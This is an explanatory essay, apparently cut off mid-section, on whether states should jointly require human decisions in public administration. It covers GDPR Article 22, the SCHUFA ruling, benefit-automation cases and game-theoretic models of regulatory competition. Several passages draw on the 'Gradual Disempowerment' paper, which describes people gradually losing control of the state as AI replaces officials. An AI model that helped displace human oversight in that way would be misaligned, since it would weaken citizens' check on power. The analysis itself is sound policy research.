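# International coordination of human-decision requirements for public administration

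## What does it mean to require a human decision in public administration?

A human-decision requirement is a legal rule that a person must take, approve or be able to review a government decision about someone. Several international texts contain rules or promises broadly of this kind, some much stricter than others. The European Union has Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, more recently, the AI Act. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy economies, has AI Principles. A government that keeps officials in charge may spend more and take longer to make decisions, and perhaps also fall behind governments that automate. International coordination here means that states accept a common requirement so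 that none of them falls behind the others by keeping it.

### Administrative decisions

An administrative decision uses public power to settle the legal position of a particular person, as when a tax office assesses a bill, a consulate refuses a visa or a welfare agency grants a benefit. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2007)7* (2007), a model code of good administration, distinguishes these individual decisions from regulatory ones, which lay down general rules. If a ministry sets an income ceiling for a disability benefit and an agency then tells a woman that her income is above it, human-decision requirements apply to the agency's decision, not the ministry's. The requirements don't cover court judgments either. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook on relations between individuals and public authorities, leaves out judicial functions and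 criminal investigations, though courts matter later, when people contest an agency's decision.

Some administrative decisions follow mechanically from the facts, while others leave the authority a choice. In the handbook, "discretionary power" means the authority's freedom to choose, from several lawful outcomes, the one it thinks most appropriate. Much of the legal argument about automation depends on whether a decision involves discretion.

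Software can make it unclear whether an administrative decision has been made. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compares how legal systems from Austria to China would treat a restaurant owner who applies online for a pandemic bonus and sees a page stating that she does not qualify. The page gives no reasons, and the platform does not let her correct anything. The hypothetical is modelled on a Dutch case in which the authority denied that such a response was a decision, but the District Court of Amsterdam held that it was. This matters because in most legal systems people can go to court only if they have a final decision to contest. According to the national experts Conticelli consulted, courts would care little whether the software applies fixed rules or has learned from data, but would be troubled if no person was involved anywhere in the procedure.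 A human-decision requirement can therefore apply to a simple web form as well as to AI.

### One claim, four designs

Suppose a woman with a fluctuating illness claims a disability benefit. The form asks how far she can walk and has room for only one number, but she can walk a kilometre on a good day and only as far as the kitchen on a bad one. The agency's software tentatively recommends refusal. The next step depends on how the procedure is designed.

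| Design | What happens to the claim | Who can change the result, and when | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Software checks the form against the criteria and issues the refusal | No official; a court, afterwards, if she sues | The agency as a body |
| Automated, with human review on request | Software issues the refusal, and the letter offers a second look | An official, after the refusal and only if she asks | The agency; also the reviewing official, once she has asked |
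| Machine proposal with prior human approval | Software drafts the refusal, and an official signs or rewrites it | The official, before it takes effect | The official who signs, and the agency |
| Human decision with machine advice | An official reads the file, consults a score or summary from the software, and decides | The official, before it takes effect | The official who decides, and the agency |

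The agency appears in every row because software cannot answer for a decision. The Council of Europe handbook states that machines "cannot be held accountable" and that the law should treat their decisions as if public officials had made them. The rows differ in whether an identifiable official is also accountable for the result.

A decision can be fully automated even when people handle the file, if none of them has the power to decide. In November 2025 Australia made an Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory in aged care. Human assessors collect the data, and the tool determines the person's funding class. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes older people who asked for reassessment because their health had declined, but were given less support by a tool their assessors could not override. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review when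 a Senate inquiry examined the issue. The Senate has since passed a bill to restore the assessors' authority to decide, but the lower house had not passed it at the time of the iTnews report.

A right to human review is of little use if the reviewer cannot change the decision. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) reported that Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) intended to have a computer program generate support plans that staff could not change. In DARU's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on 'Computer-Generated NDIS Plans'*, disability organisations objected that the tribunal hearing appeals would also be unable to vary a plan. Previously, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*, algorithms proposed a typical support package based on a person's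 age, disability and level of function, and the process allowed changes when the package did not fit. Even when a reviewer has full powers, claimants have to know they can ask for a review, and they go without the money while they wait.

Nevada's plan for contested unemployment claims is a purer case of machine proposal with prior human approval. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses the plan, in which an AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends a ruling. A human referee then signs or revises the ruling, and if the referee revises it, the department investigates the discrepancy. Formally, the referee decides before anything takes effect. But the plan aimed to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, and it is hard to see how anyone could read a hearing transcript in that time. Signing is also easier than revising, since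 only revisions lead to an investigation.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs claims to give humans the largest role among the four designs. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that the department's deputy information chief told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim and AI only supports the work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gives a similar assurance that staff will always make the decision when a model picks out Universal Credit claims for checking. But the model still influences who is checked, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites researchers who found that only 21 per cent of reviews turn up a payment error. The other claimants bore the burden of a check regardless of who made the final decision.

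### Decision, review and oversight

International texts call for human involvement in different senses, and readers can easily mistake a weaker requirement for a stronger one. A *prior human decision* means that a person decides, or approves the machine's proposal, before the decision takes effect. The Nevada referee and the veterans' claims examiner both make such decisions, at least formally. *Human review* means that a person re-examines an automated decision afterwards, usually at the affected individual's request. *Human oversight* means that people who can understand, override or stop the system supervise it, without necessarily deciding each case.

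Oversight is the loosest of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data-protection rules within the EU's own institutions, describes it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers practical matters such as whether operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal and whether someone audits a sample of the decision logs, for instance 10 per cent. Overseeing a system is no substitute for having a person decide each case, or vice versa. An agency could satisfy the whole checklist without anyone opening the disability claimant's file, and an official could decide her case with great care while nobody noticed that the software had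 begun to misjudge fluctuating illnesses in general. The checklist itself warns that data-protection law and the AI Act provide for human intervention "in different contexts".

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to "solely automated" decisions, which *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on the concept, interprets as decisions made without *meaningful* human intervention. A decision may therefore be solely automated in law even when an official approves it, if the official approves whatever appears on the screen. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and recommends that agencies presume a system is deciding by itself wherever its operators rely heavily on it, as people in experiments often do.

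### Why people, and why machines

The agency is accountable for the result under all four designs, so accountability is a weaker reason for requiring human decisions than it seems, although it is the reason people give most readily. A human decision does provide an official who can be questioned about it. The Council of Europe recommendation requires authorities to state the legal and factual grounds of an individual decision, at least where it affects rights, and an official who weighed those grounds is better placed to defend or correct them than one who only received the output.

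The argument from discretion is about cases that the rule-writers did not foresee, such as an illness that comes and goes. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should pass a claim to a person when income records conflict or the applicant reports hardship that no document shows. That would leave routine claims to the software, but it works only if the software can identify the unusual ones, and the EDPS warns that systems often assess their own limits poorly. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) goes further, arguing that the usual argument for replacing flawed humans with machines fails to account for the emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people.

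The recommendation also includes a right to be heard. An authority that intends to decide against someone must normally let that person give her views first. If the claimant can explain her bad days only when a human reviews the refusal, the right has not been fully honoured. Because the duty covers only adverse decisions, it gives no reason to object to software that grants benefits and sends every likely refusal to an official.

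The argument from democratic control is different because it does not depend on who judges the claim more accurately. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over society by small steps, points out that human officials use their own judgement when applying the law at every level of the state, and that security forces staff can refuse orders. On this view, even mediocre officials are a check on power. The strength of that check depends on how many officials there are across the state, so a careful review of one woman's claim does little to strengthen it.

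But automation has clear advantages. The US veterans' agency had 600,000 pending claims in the summer of 2026, and each month of delay affects people who may be entitled to the money. The Council of Europe handbook lists low cost and round-the-clock availability, and notes that software could use data the state already holds to pay benefits to people who never applied. It could also free officials for the complicated cases. Automation could make decisions more consistent too, since two officials may read the same medical file differently, and one of them may be prejudiced. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, accepts that automation might neutralise human bias but notes that the algorithm may carry biases of its own. *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?*, a UNSW commentary named after an Australian scheme that used software to pursue welfare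 debts, acknowledges that disabled people know human bias all too well. It still opposes removing discretion, because any error in the data would then carry through to the person's budget.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems their owners can control do not take bribes or defy their superiors out of conviction. This is an improvement where officials are corrupt or arbitrary, but it also means that such a system will not refuse a wrongful order on principle, as an official might.

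Legal scholars are divided on whether the requirement should be kept. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *A Right to a Better Decision*, he found each possible justification inadequate and held that people should have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, and looks for other legal ways to foster human agency. These criticisms seem strongest on accuracy. If software judged fluctuating illnesses better than officials do, it would be hard to defend keeping the officials on grounds of accuracy. The criticisms are weaker against the claimant's interest in a hearing before the refusal, and better individual decisions would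 not answer the argument from democratic control.

### Competition between states and the force of their promises

Concern about democratic control is also the reason to move from domestic law to international coordination. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their populations partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and administrators, and that AI could gradually remove this need. They expect rivalry to speed the process because a country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that hands more power to machines. They also cite cheaper administration and tighter control as incentives, but a government without rivals would have these incentives too, and an agreement with other states would not remove them. Their argument about rivalry stresses military, economic and diplomatic advantages, which are only distantly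 related to the work of a benefits office. Whether slow welfare decisions put a country at a disadvantage depends on what each country gains when the other automates. The paper makes an argument about incentives and does not measure their effects. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanism behind this scenario and a related one.

States that want to hold each other to a human-decision requirement can choose between instruments that differ greatly in legal force. An EU regulation, such as the GDPR or the AI Act, is law in every member state without national parliaments having to enact it, so the disability claimant could rely directly on the rights it grants in a national court. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A state must ratify the Framework Convention to be bound by it, because signing alone is not enough. What the claimant could then demand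 in court depends on how her country gives the treaty effect in domestic law.

Soft law, such as the OECD AI Principles and the recommendation on good administration, creates no legal obligation. The recommendation asks governments to adopt its code, but they are free not to. According to the Council of Europe handbook, such recommendations still have political and moral authority, because the member states agreed to adopt them and many apply them in practice. The claimant could sue on a national statute that copied the recommendation, but not on the recommendation itself.

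## When would an agreement remove the cost of keeping humans in charge?

An agreement between states changes what other governments do, so it can spare a country only the costs of human decision-making that depend on other governments. Much of the cost arises regardless of what they do.

### Domestic cost and competitive penalty

Suppose a country leaves its disability claims to officials when software could decide them. It pays the officials' salaries, claimants wait longer for their money, and officials make some mistakes that the software would have avoided. This is the *domestic cost* of human decisions, and the country would bear it even if no other country existed. The three hours per unemployment ruling that Nevada wanted to cut were a domestic cost, and a foreign government's promise to keep its own referees would not have reduced them.

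The *competitive penalty* is what the country loses because other states automate. A manufacturer might build its next factory across the border, where software grants the permit in a day. A rival might save money on clerks and spend it on its army. An agreement that kept other states from automating would remove these losses. The domestic cost is whatever would remain if every rival agreed to keep humans in charge and complied.

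If a country raises taxes to pay its officials, the tax is a domestic cost, and the business it loses to countries with lower taxes is part of the competitive penalty. An agreement might bring back that business, but the country would still have to pay the officials.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows when an agreement is worth having. Two similar states each choose whether to keep humans in charge of administrative decisions or automate them. If both automate, each scores 0. A state that keeps humans in charge gains 5 from doing so but loses 3 at home. If only one state automates, it gains 4 and the other loses a further 4. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones in this form.

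| | If the rival keeps humans | If the rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| A state that keeps humans gets | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 3 − 4 = −2 |
| A state that automates gets | 4 | 0 |

A state gains 2 by automating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore automate and get 0, although each would get 2 if both kept humans in charge. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise would not solve it, because each state would gain 2 by breaking the promise whether or not it trusted the other. An agreement works if a state expects to lose more than 2 by breaking it. If only half of all breaches are detected, the loss from a detected breach must exceed 4.

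The states might keep to an agreement without an outside enforcer if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each keeps humans until the other automates, and then automates for good. Automating first brings a state 4 once and nothing afterwards, while restraint brings 2 every year. Restraint is the better choice as long as a state values each year's result at least half as much as the previous year's. But automation is an awkward threat, because a state that carries it out gives up human decisions it values and can't easily go back once it has dismissed its officials.

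If the domestic cost rises from 3 to 6 and nothing else changes, human decisions cost more than they are worth. Two states that both keep them get −1 each and would rather both automate. An agreement could still hold them to human decisions, but neither would want to sign it, because a state's domestic cost does not fall when its neighbour bears the same cost.

If the domestic cost is again 3 but a state gains only 1 by automating alone, it prefers to keep humans when it expects its rival to keep them, since 2 is better than 1. It would automate only out of fear that the rival might do so first and leave it with −2. This is an assurance game, in which the states need confidence in each other more than they need punishments. With these numbers, a state does better on average by keeping humans if it believes the chance that its rival will do the same is above two in three. A public declaration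 might give each state that much confidence, especially if each let the other see what its offices were doing.

Finally, suppose a state gains 1 if only it automates and loses 1 if only its rival does. A state that keeps humans while its rival automates still gets a payoff of 1, which is better than the 0 it would get by automating too. It keeps them whatever the rival does. The competitive penalty is too small to change either state's choice, so no agreement is needed.

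| What differs from the first game | Both keep humans | Only one keeps humans | Both automate | Is an agreement useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 each | −2 for that state, 4 for its rival | 0 each | Yes, with enforcement |
| Domestic cost of 6 | −1 each | −5 for that state, 4 for its rival | 0 each | No, neither state wants it |
| Gain of 1 from automating alone | 2 each | −2 for that state, 1 for its rival | 0 each | Yes, and mutual assurance is enough |
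| Gain and loss both 1 | 2 each | 1 for that state, 1 for its rival | 0 each | No, both keep humans anyway |

The pattern depends on the net value of human decisions to a state, meaning their benefits minus their domestic burdens. This net value is 2 in the first game. States face a prisoner's dilemma when it is above zero but smaller than both the gain from automating alone and the loss from falling behind. An enforced agreement does what its supporters hope only within this fairly narrow range.

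It also matters whose valuation the 5 represents, because governments sign treaties, not citizens. Much of the value of human decisions lies in what they provide to people who depend on the state, or in the check that officials place on those in power. Kulveit and colleagues list tighter control among the incentives to automate, and a government attracted by it might put the figure at 2 where its citizens would put it at 5. Based on its own figure, that government would turn down an agreement that its citizens would have wanted.

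### What theories of regulatory competition predict

Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about whether competition between governments weakens public services and protective rules. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, gave an optimistic account. He supposed that towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, such as schools, police and beaches, and that people move to whichever town suits them best. Their choice of where to live shows what they want from government. On this view, people who cared about human decisions would settle where officials still made them, and a common international rule would only narrow their choice.

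But the model makes strong assumptions: people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't need to live near a job. It also assumes that one town's services don't affect another town, which rules out the competitive penalty from the start. A woman who lives on a disability benefit can't realistically choose which country to live in. Tiebout thought that his argument applied with less force to state governments than to local ones, so it would presumably apply even less to nations. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) worked out a rigorous version of the theory and used a series of examples to show that its good results can fail without the special assumptions.

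Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, built a model in which competition does harm. Many identical communities share a fixed national stock of capital, which moves to wherever it earns most. Each community pays for services partly through a tax on the capital within its borders, and each believes that a higher tax will drive some of that capital out. It therefore stops buying services at the point where

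value of the last dollar of services = 1 / (1 − e)

Here *e* is the percentage of its capital that a community expects to lose if it raises its tax rate by 1 per cent of the present rate. If *e* is 0.2, the community will fund services only if the last dollar spent brings at least $1.25 in benefits, so it would not fund human review that cost a dollar and brought benefits of $1.10. Because all the communities are alike and set the same tax, no capital actually moves. Each gives up worthwhile services because it fears losing capital, though none would lose any if they all raised the tax together.

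This is a real case for coordination, but the tax causes the problem in the model. A community that could pay for services with a flat charge on its residents would fund the $1.10 review. So part of the competitive penalty for human decision-making may depend on how a state raises the money to pay its officials. An agreement on taxing capital could remove that part, even if it contained no rules about officials.

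Scharpf (1997) applied similar reasoning to Europe's welfare states in *Balancing Positive and Negative Integration*. He argued that once governments lose control of their economic borders, they compete for business in a contest with "all the characteristics of a Prisoner's Dilemma game", and may all end up with less protection than any of them prefers. Germany removed employment security in firms with ten or fewer workers and, like Sweden, cut sick pay, while France reduced employers' social insurance contributions. If every country responds to such measures with its own, none improves its position relative to the others.

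Scharpf also doubted the remedy. Common European rules required near-unanimous consent from governments that differed in wealth, institutions and ideology, so serious conflicts of interest often blocked them. Human-decision requirements would face the same difficulty, because countries differ in how much their administrations cost and how much people trust them. However, his examples are mostly rules that raise firms' costs. Requiring an official to decide benefit claims raises the state's costs and affects firms only through taxes, so competition probably puts less pressure on such a rule. Requiring an official to decide factory permits is closer to his examples.

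Researchers have had trouble finding races to the bottom, in which countries undercut each other's standards in turn. In *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, Radaelli reviewed the evidence and concluded that regulation is not a major factor in where firms locate, and that governments show little inclination to keep lowering their standards, even in conditions that should encourage this, such as the EU's single market. Researchers at Scharpf's institute have documented cases of competitive deregulation, however, and Radaelli acknowledges continuing disagreement about what the evidence implies. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) tested the theory on the environmental policies of 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top.

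These findings should lower estimates of the competitive penalty, though they apply imperfectly to public administration. Radaelli lists delay, along with labour costs and access to markets, among the factors that do influence where industry locates, and delay is a large part of the burden of human decisions. Firms may accept strict environmental rules but still avoid a country where a permit decision takes a year.

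The usual explanation for races to the top doesn't fit public administration well either. Radaelli credits it to David Vogel, who argued that countries raise their standards to keep access to the markets of stricter countries. A country with strict car-emission rules can refuse to import dirty cars. No country exports its benefit decisions, so a state that keeps humans in charge has nothing comparable to refuse. Suppliers might carry a standard across borders to some extent. Radaelli notes that multinational companies often find it efficient to apply the strictest standard they face to all their operations. A company selling case-management software to twenty governments might do the same and build in a step for human approval, but each government would still decide whether to use it.

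Races to the bottom may also be rare because states already cooperate. Holzinger and Knill (2004), in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, attribute the weak evidence for such races partly to cooperation at EU level, which counteracts the competition. If they are right, the record of environmental policy doesn't show that states could have done without agreements. For human-decision requirements, it supports only the conclusion that nobody should assume a race merely because the theory allows for one.

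Where a dilemma does exist, the theory of treaties is discouraging. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements, so the members have to make compliance worthwhile themselves. One of its two models is a game that countries repeat indefinitely, as in the two-state example above. It adds the condition that members must not be tempted to forgive a breach and start afresh, because countries won't be deterred by a punishment they expect to lapse. In both models, treaties improve little on having no treaty when many countries share the resource.

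His result may be too pessimistic for public administration. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes climate protection as an international public good, which means that every country benefits from it, whoever pays. A country that cuts its emissions alone therefore gets only a small share of the benefit. It has a stronger reason to keep its officials even if no other country does, because its own people get all of the benefit. EU states are also unusual in having a common court that can enforce their agreements.

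### Evidence of a penalty between administrations

Direct evidence of a competitive penalty would show that one country lost investment, skilled migrants, revenue or influence because another had automated its administration. The reasons governments and international bodies gave in 2025 and 2026 for automating are much weaker evidence, and most concern domestic cost.

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced one of the most ambitious plans, to move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* lists the aims as lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services. The UAE would have these reasons even if every other country kept its human staff. But the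 announcement also emphasises being the first government in the world to do this on a large scale, and the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the new standards.

A month later the UAE's minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, came closer to claiming a competitive penalty. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) quotes him as predicting that early adopters would lead "global governance and competitiveness indexes", while governments that fell behind risked "a widening capability gap". One country can rise in an index's rankings only if another falls, but a lower rank may not harm a country in any way its people would notice. The minister was also promoting his own government's programme, so his remark is better evidence of what motivates the UAE than of what other countries stand to lose.

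The programme may involve less automated decision-making than the announcement suggests. The agents the UAE presented in May handle procurement, tax audits and technical support, and help customer-service staff respond faster. Of these, the tax-audit agent seems the most likely to affect decisions about particular people or firms. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, judged the target achievable if it covers services in which AI only assists. He thought problems of trust and accountability still constrained fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Another country might therefore dismiss its officials to keep up with the UAE when the UAE had kept its own.

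OECD (2025) also warned that governments that do not adopt AI may miss gains in efficiency and effectiveness and see a wider gap between public and private sector capacity. That gap lies within each country, so an agreement with other countries would not close it. The claims backlog at the US veterans' department was a domestic problem too.

According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 OECD countries use AI in at least one area of government, most of all in internal processes and public services. That figure counts any use, including summarising documents, so it doesn't show how many countries let software decide cases. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* found that many projects were still pilots and that governments measured results and returns poorly. A government that can't yet tell what it gains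 from its own automation has little basis for estimating how much another country's automation disadvantages it.

Governments may still act on a penalty that they only believe in. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, disputes that overseeing AI weakens a country in an arms race. It cites Paul Scharre's view that AI competition is better described as a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. In the two-state game, a government that wrongly believes it will lose 4 automates just as readily as one that is right. If the real loss is 1, better information would solve the problem more easily than a treaty.

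The penalty probably also varies a lot between kinds of decision. An investor waiting for a permit or an engineer waiting for a visa can go to another country, but most disability claimants can't. Human decisions may therefore carry the smallest competitive penalty where people most depend on the outcome. The main exception would be a country that automates its welfare system and uses the savings to compete with its rivals, such as by cutting business taxes or buying weapons. The size of the savings would then matter more than the kind of decision.

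### What more capable AI would change

Better AI could raise the domestic cost of human decisions even if officials work as they do now, because that cost is measured against the best available machine. If software becomes faster and more accurate, keeping the official means giving up more speed and accuracy. Kulveit and colleagues expect more powerful AI to increase the competitive pressure as well. Governments may also struggle to keep up with these improvements. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), a working group of government officials, writing in a personal capacity, says that the systems' abilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

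These two increases have opposite effects on the case for an agreement. Suppose two states begin with a domestic cost of 3, and the gain and loss from acting alone are both 1. They keep humans in charge and need no agreement. If better AI raises the gain and the loss to 4, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and an enforced agreement would help both. If AI then raises the domestic cost to 6, neither state wants the agreement. States may need and want an agreement only for a limited period, and those that wait for clear evidence of a penalty could miss it.

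The domestic cost need not rise that far, because AI can also reduce the cost of a human decision by finding the relevant page of a medical file or drafting the reasons. This would help only if the official still made the decision, which is doubtful when a plan allows five minutes per case. The worth of human decisions might rise too. Someone who accepts the argument from democratic control could hold that officials matter more as machines become powerful enough to replace them. If the worth of human decisions rose from 5 to 8, a domestic cost of 6 would again leave a net benefit of 2, and an agreement would again be worth having.

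### Four tests for a commitment

The game also indicates that, to remove a competitive disadvantage, an agreement must bind the relevant rivals, require the conduct that causes the disadvantage, let others observe whether a state complies, and impose a consequence for breach. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, similarly argues that a climate treaty must meet three requirements together: attract participants, make them comply, and demand substantial cuts in emissions.

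The relevant rivals are the states whose automation causes the loss. For engineers' visas, these are other countries that engineers might choose, and for military administration, potential enemies. An agreement among friendly states with similar laws may leave out the rival that matters most. Partial membership can still help if the loss depends on how much of a state's competition comes from countries that automate. Suppose outsiders account for a quarter of a member's competition. The member then loses 1 instead of 4, and is still 1 better off than if everyone had automated. If outsiders account for more than half, the member is worse off than if everyone had automated.

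A commitment must also require what states are tempted to stop doing. Barrett points out that almost every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and complied fully, but the convention did not require anyone to reduce emissions. A human-decision rule could fail in the same way. If officials can comply by just signing the machine's proposals, a state can keep a few officials to sign and automate the rest of the work. Even with every state complying, rivals that still had people make the decisions would then be at nearly the same disadvantage as without an agreement.

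Observation matters because states respond to what they believe their rivals are doing. A tariff is visible at the border, but even people inside an agency may struggle to tell whether an official weighed a file or just clicked "approve". The harder a breach is to detect, the larger the consequence must be to deter it. If outsiders noticed only one breach in ten, the consequence would have to exceed 20 to outweigh a gain of 2. Few governments would impose anything so severe over the staffing of a benefits office, so whether such a rule could work depends heavily on inspection methods.

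The consequence has to be one that other states would carry out. Barrett's example of success is the World Trade Organization, which authorised the EU to answer unlawful American steel tariffs with tariffs of its own. The United States withdrew its tariffs before the EU had imposed any. An assurance game requires less, because a state has no reason to cheat if it trusts its rivals to comply. A government in that situation could offer to keep humans in charge if others did. But a government can't be certain which game it is in, and conditional offers have a poor record in climate policy. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax on condition that other OECD countries adopted one. They refused, and the Community dropped the proposal.

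Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. After the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Canada and Japan demanded more generous accounting rules before they would ratify, and negotiators kept members in the treaty by requiring less of them. Negotiators of a human-decision rule could likewise attract more governments by accepting a brief human check in place of a real decision, but each such concession would let members automate more and so restore part of the penalty for keeping humans in charge that the agreement was meant to remove.

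## What does Article 22 of the GDPR require of public authorities?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement. Since 2018 it has bound public authorities in every EU country and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, so thirty states already share some form of human-decision requirement. Whether it could remove a competitive penalty among them depends on how much automation it forbids. It forbids less than its opening words suggest, because a government can authorise such decisions by law.

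### From a French law to a European one

The rule began in France, where *Le Monde* revealed in 1974 that the government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data-protection law of January 1978. Article 2 of that law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on a computer's profile of them. An administrative authority could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for its decision. Article 3 let people find out and contest the reasoning behind automated results that an authority used against them.

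The French ban had no exception for decisions that another law authorised, but it covered only decisions that assessed behaviour on the basis of a profile of someone's personality. Software that multiplied an income by a tax rate made no such assessment, so a tax office could send the bill without any official looking at it.

The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required member states to give everyone the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. When the Commission explained its draft in 1992, it worried that people might give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective, and abdicate their own responsibility. The word "solely" did little to prevent this, because an official who gave the output too much weight could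 still claim to have made the decision.

The Directive also introduced an exception that French law had lacked. A decision could be fully automated if a law authorised it and laid down measures to protect the person's legitimate interests. The GDPR keeps this exception almost unchanged in Article 22(2)(b).

The GDPR replaced the Directive in 2018. Article 22 mentions profiling only as one example of automated processing, so on the usual reading it also covers software that applies fixed rules. Recital 71 still refers to decisions that evaluate "personal aspects", which gives some support to a narrower reading. (Recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. They guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.)

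### What counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22(1) covers a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Each part of this definition leaves an authority some room to argue that its software is not covered.

The EU's Court of Justice considered the meaning of "decision" in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the bureau what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision. The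 regional data-protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, and the applicant sued.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, people would lose protection because the bureau would fall outside Article 22 and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

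The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office. Suppose software scores the disability claimant, and officials refuse nearly everyone who scores below 40. Even if an official signs her refusal, the score may count as the decision under Article 22. A European agency that copied Nevada's five-minute rulings would run the same risk.

The ruling's scope is less clear. The case concerned two private companies and a loan contract, and the Court's answer refers to a third party that receives the score. An agency that calculates its own scores has no third party, although a court could reach the same result by asking whether the agency's official had any real influence on the decision. The Court also did not define when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. An agency whose officials depart from the score in a third of cases could probably argue that they decide, while one whose officials depart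 from it in one case in a hundred would struggle to do so.

The word "solely" raises the question of whether Article 22 covers decisions that officials approve without examining them. The data-protection authorities' joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. These criteria are sensible, but they set no minimum time per case or rate of disagreement with the system that an inspector could check.

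The effects of a decision are usually easier to establish in government than in business. The guidelines give denying a housing benefit, refusing entry to a country and denying citizenship as examples of legal effects. Article 22 also covers favourable decisions, so a decision to grant a benefit without human involvement must fit an exception too. Selecting someone for a fraud check is a harder case. The selection alone does not change what the person is entitled to, but it may affect them significantly if the agency suspends payments until the check is over.

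Some decisions fall outside the GDPR. It protects living people, not companies, so a manufacturer that applies for a factory permit can't rely on Article 22, although a self-employed baker can. It also doesn't apply to national security, which remains each member state's responsibility. Military administration and permits for firms are among the areas where a competitive penalty seemed most plausible, and Article 22 mostly leaves states free to automate both.

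### A prohibition or a right to object?

Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. For years lawyers disagreed about whether these words prohibit such decisions or only let people object to them. If the disability claimant has to object, the agency can lawfully send automated refusals to everyone and reconsider only the cases of people who know they can object. Under a prohibition, the agency breaks the law with the first refusal unless an exception applies.

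The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right to object rather than a prohibition. The article is in the chapter on individual rights, next to rights that people exercise by making a request, such as access to their data. On the same day as the GDPR, the EU also adopted a directive on police data that requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions. This suggests that lawmakers would have written Article 22 as an explicit prohibition if they had wanted one.

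The exceptions, however, suggest that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions by default, rather than only giving people a right to object. One exception allows an automated decision if the person has given explicit consent. Requiring that consent would make little sense if an organisation could automate decisions until someone objected.

In *SCHUFA* the Court sided with the second reading, describing Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person invokes it. The Court said this in its reasoning rather than in its formal answer to the German court, but national courts and authorities are unlikely to ignore it. An authority therefore needs an exception before it starts using the system.

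### The exceptions open to a government

Article 22(2) permits solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them.

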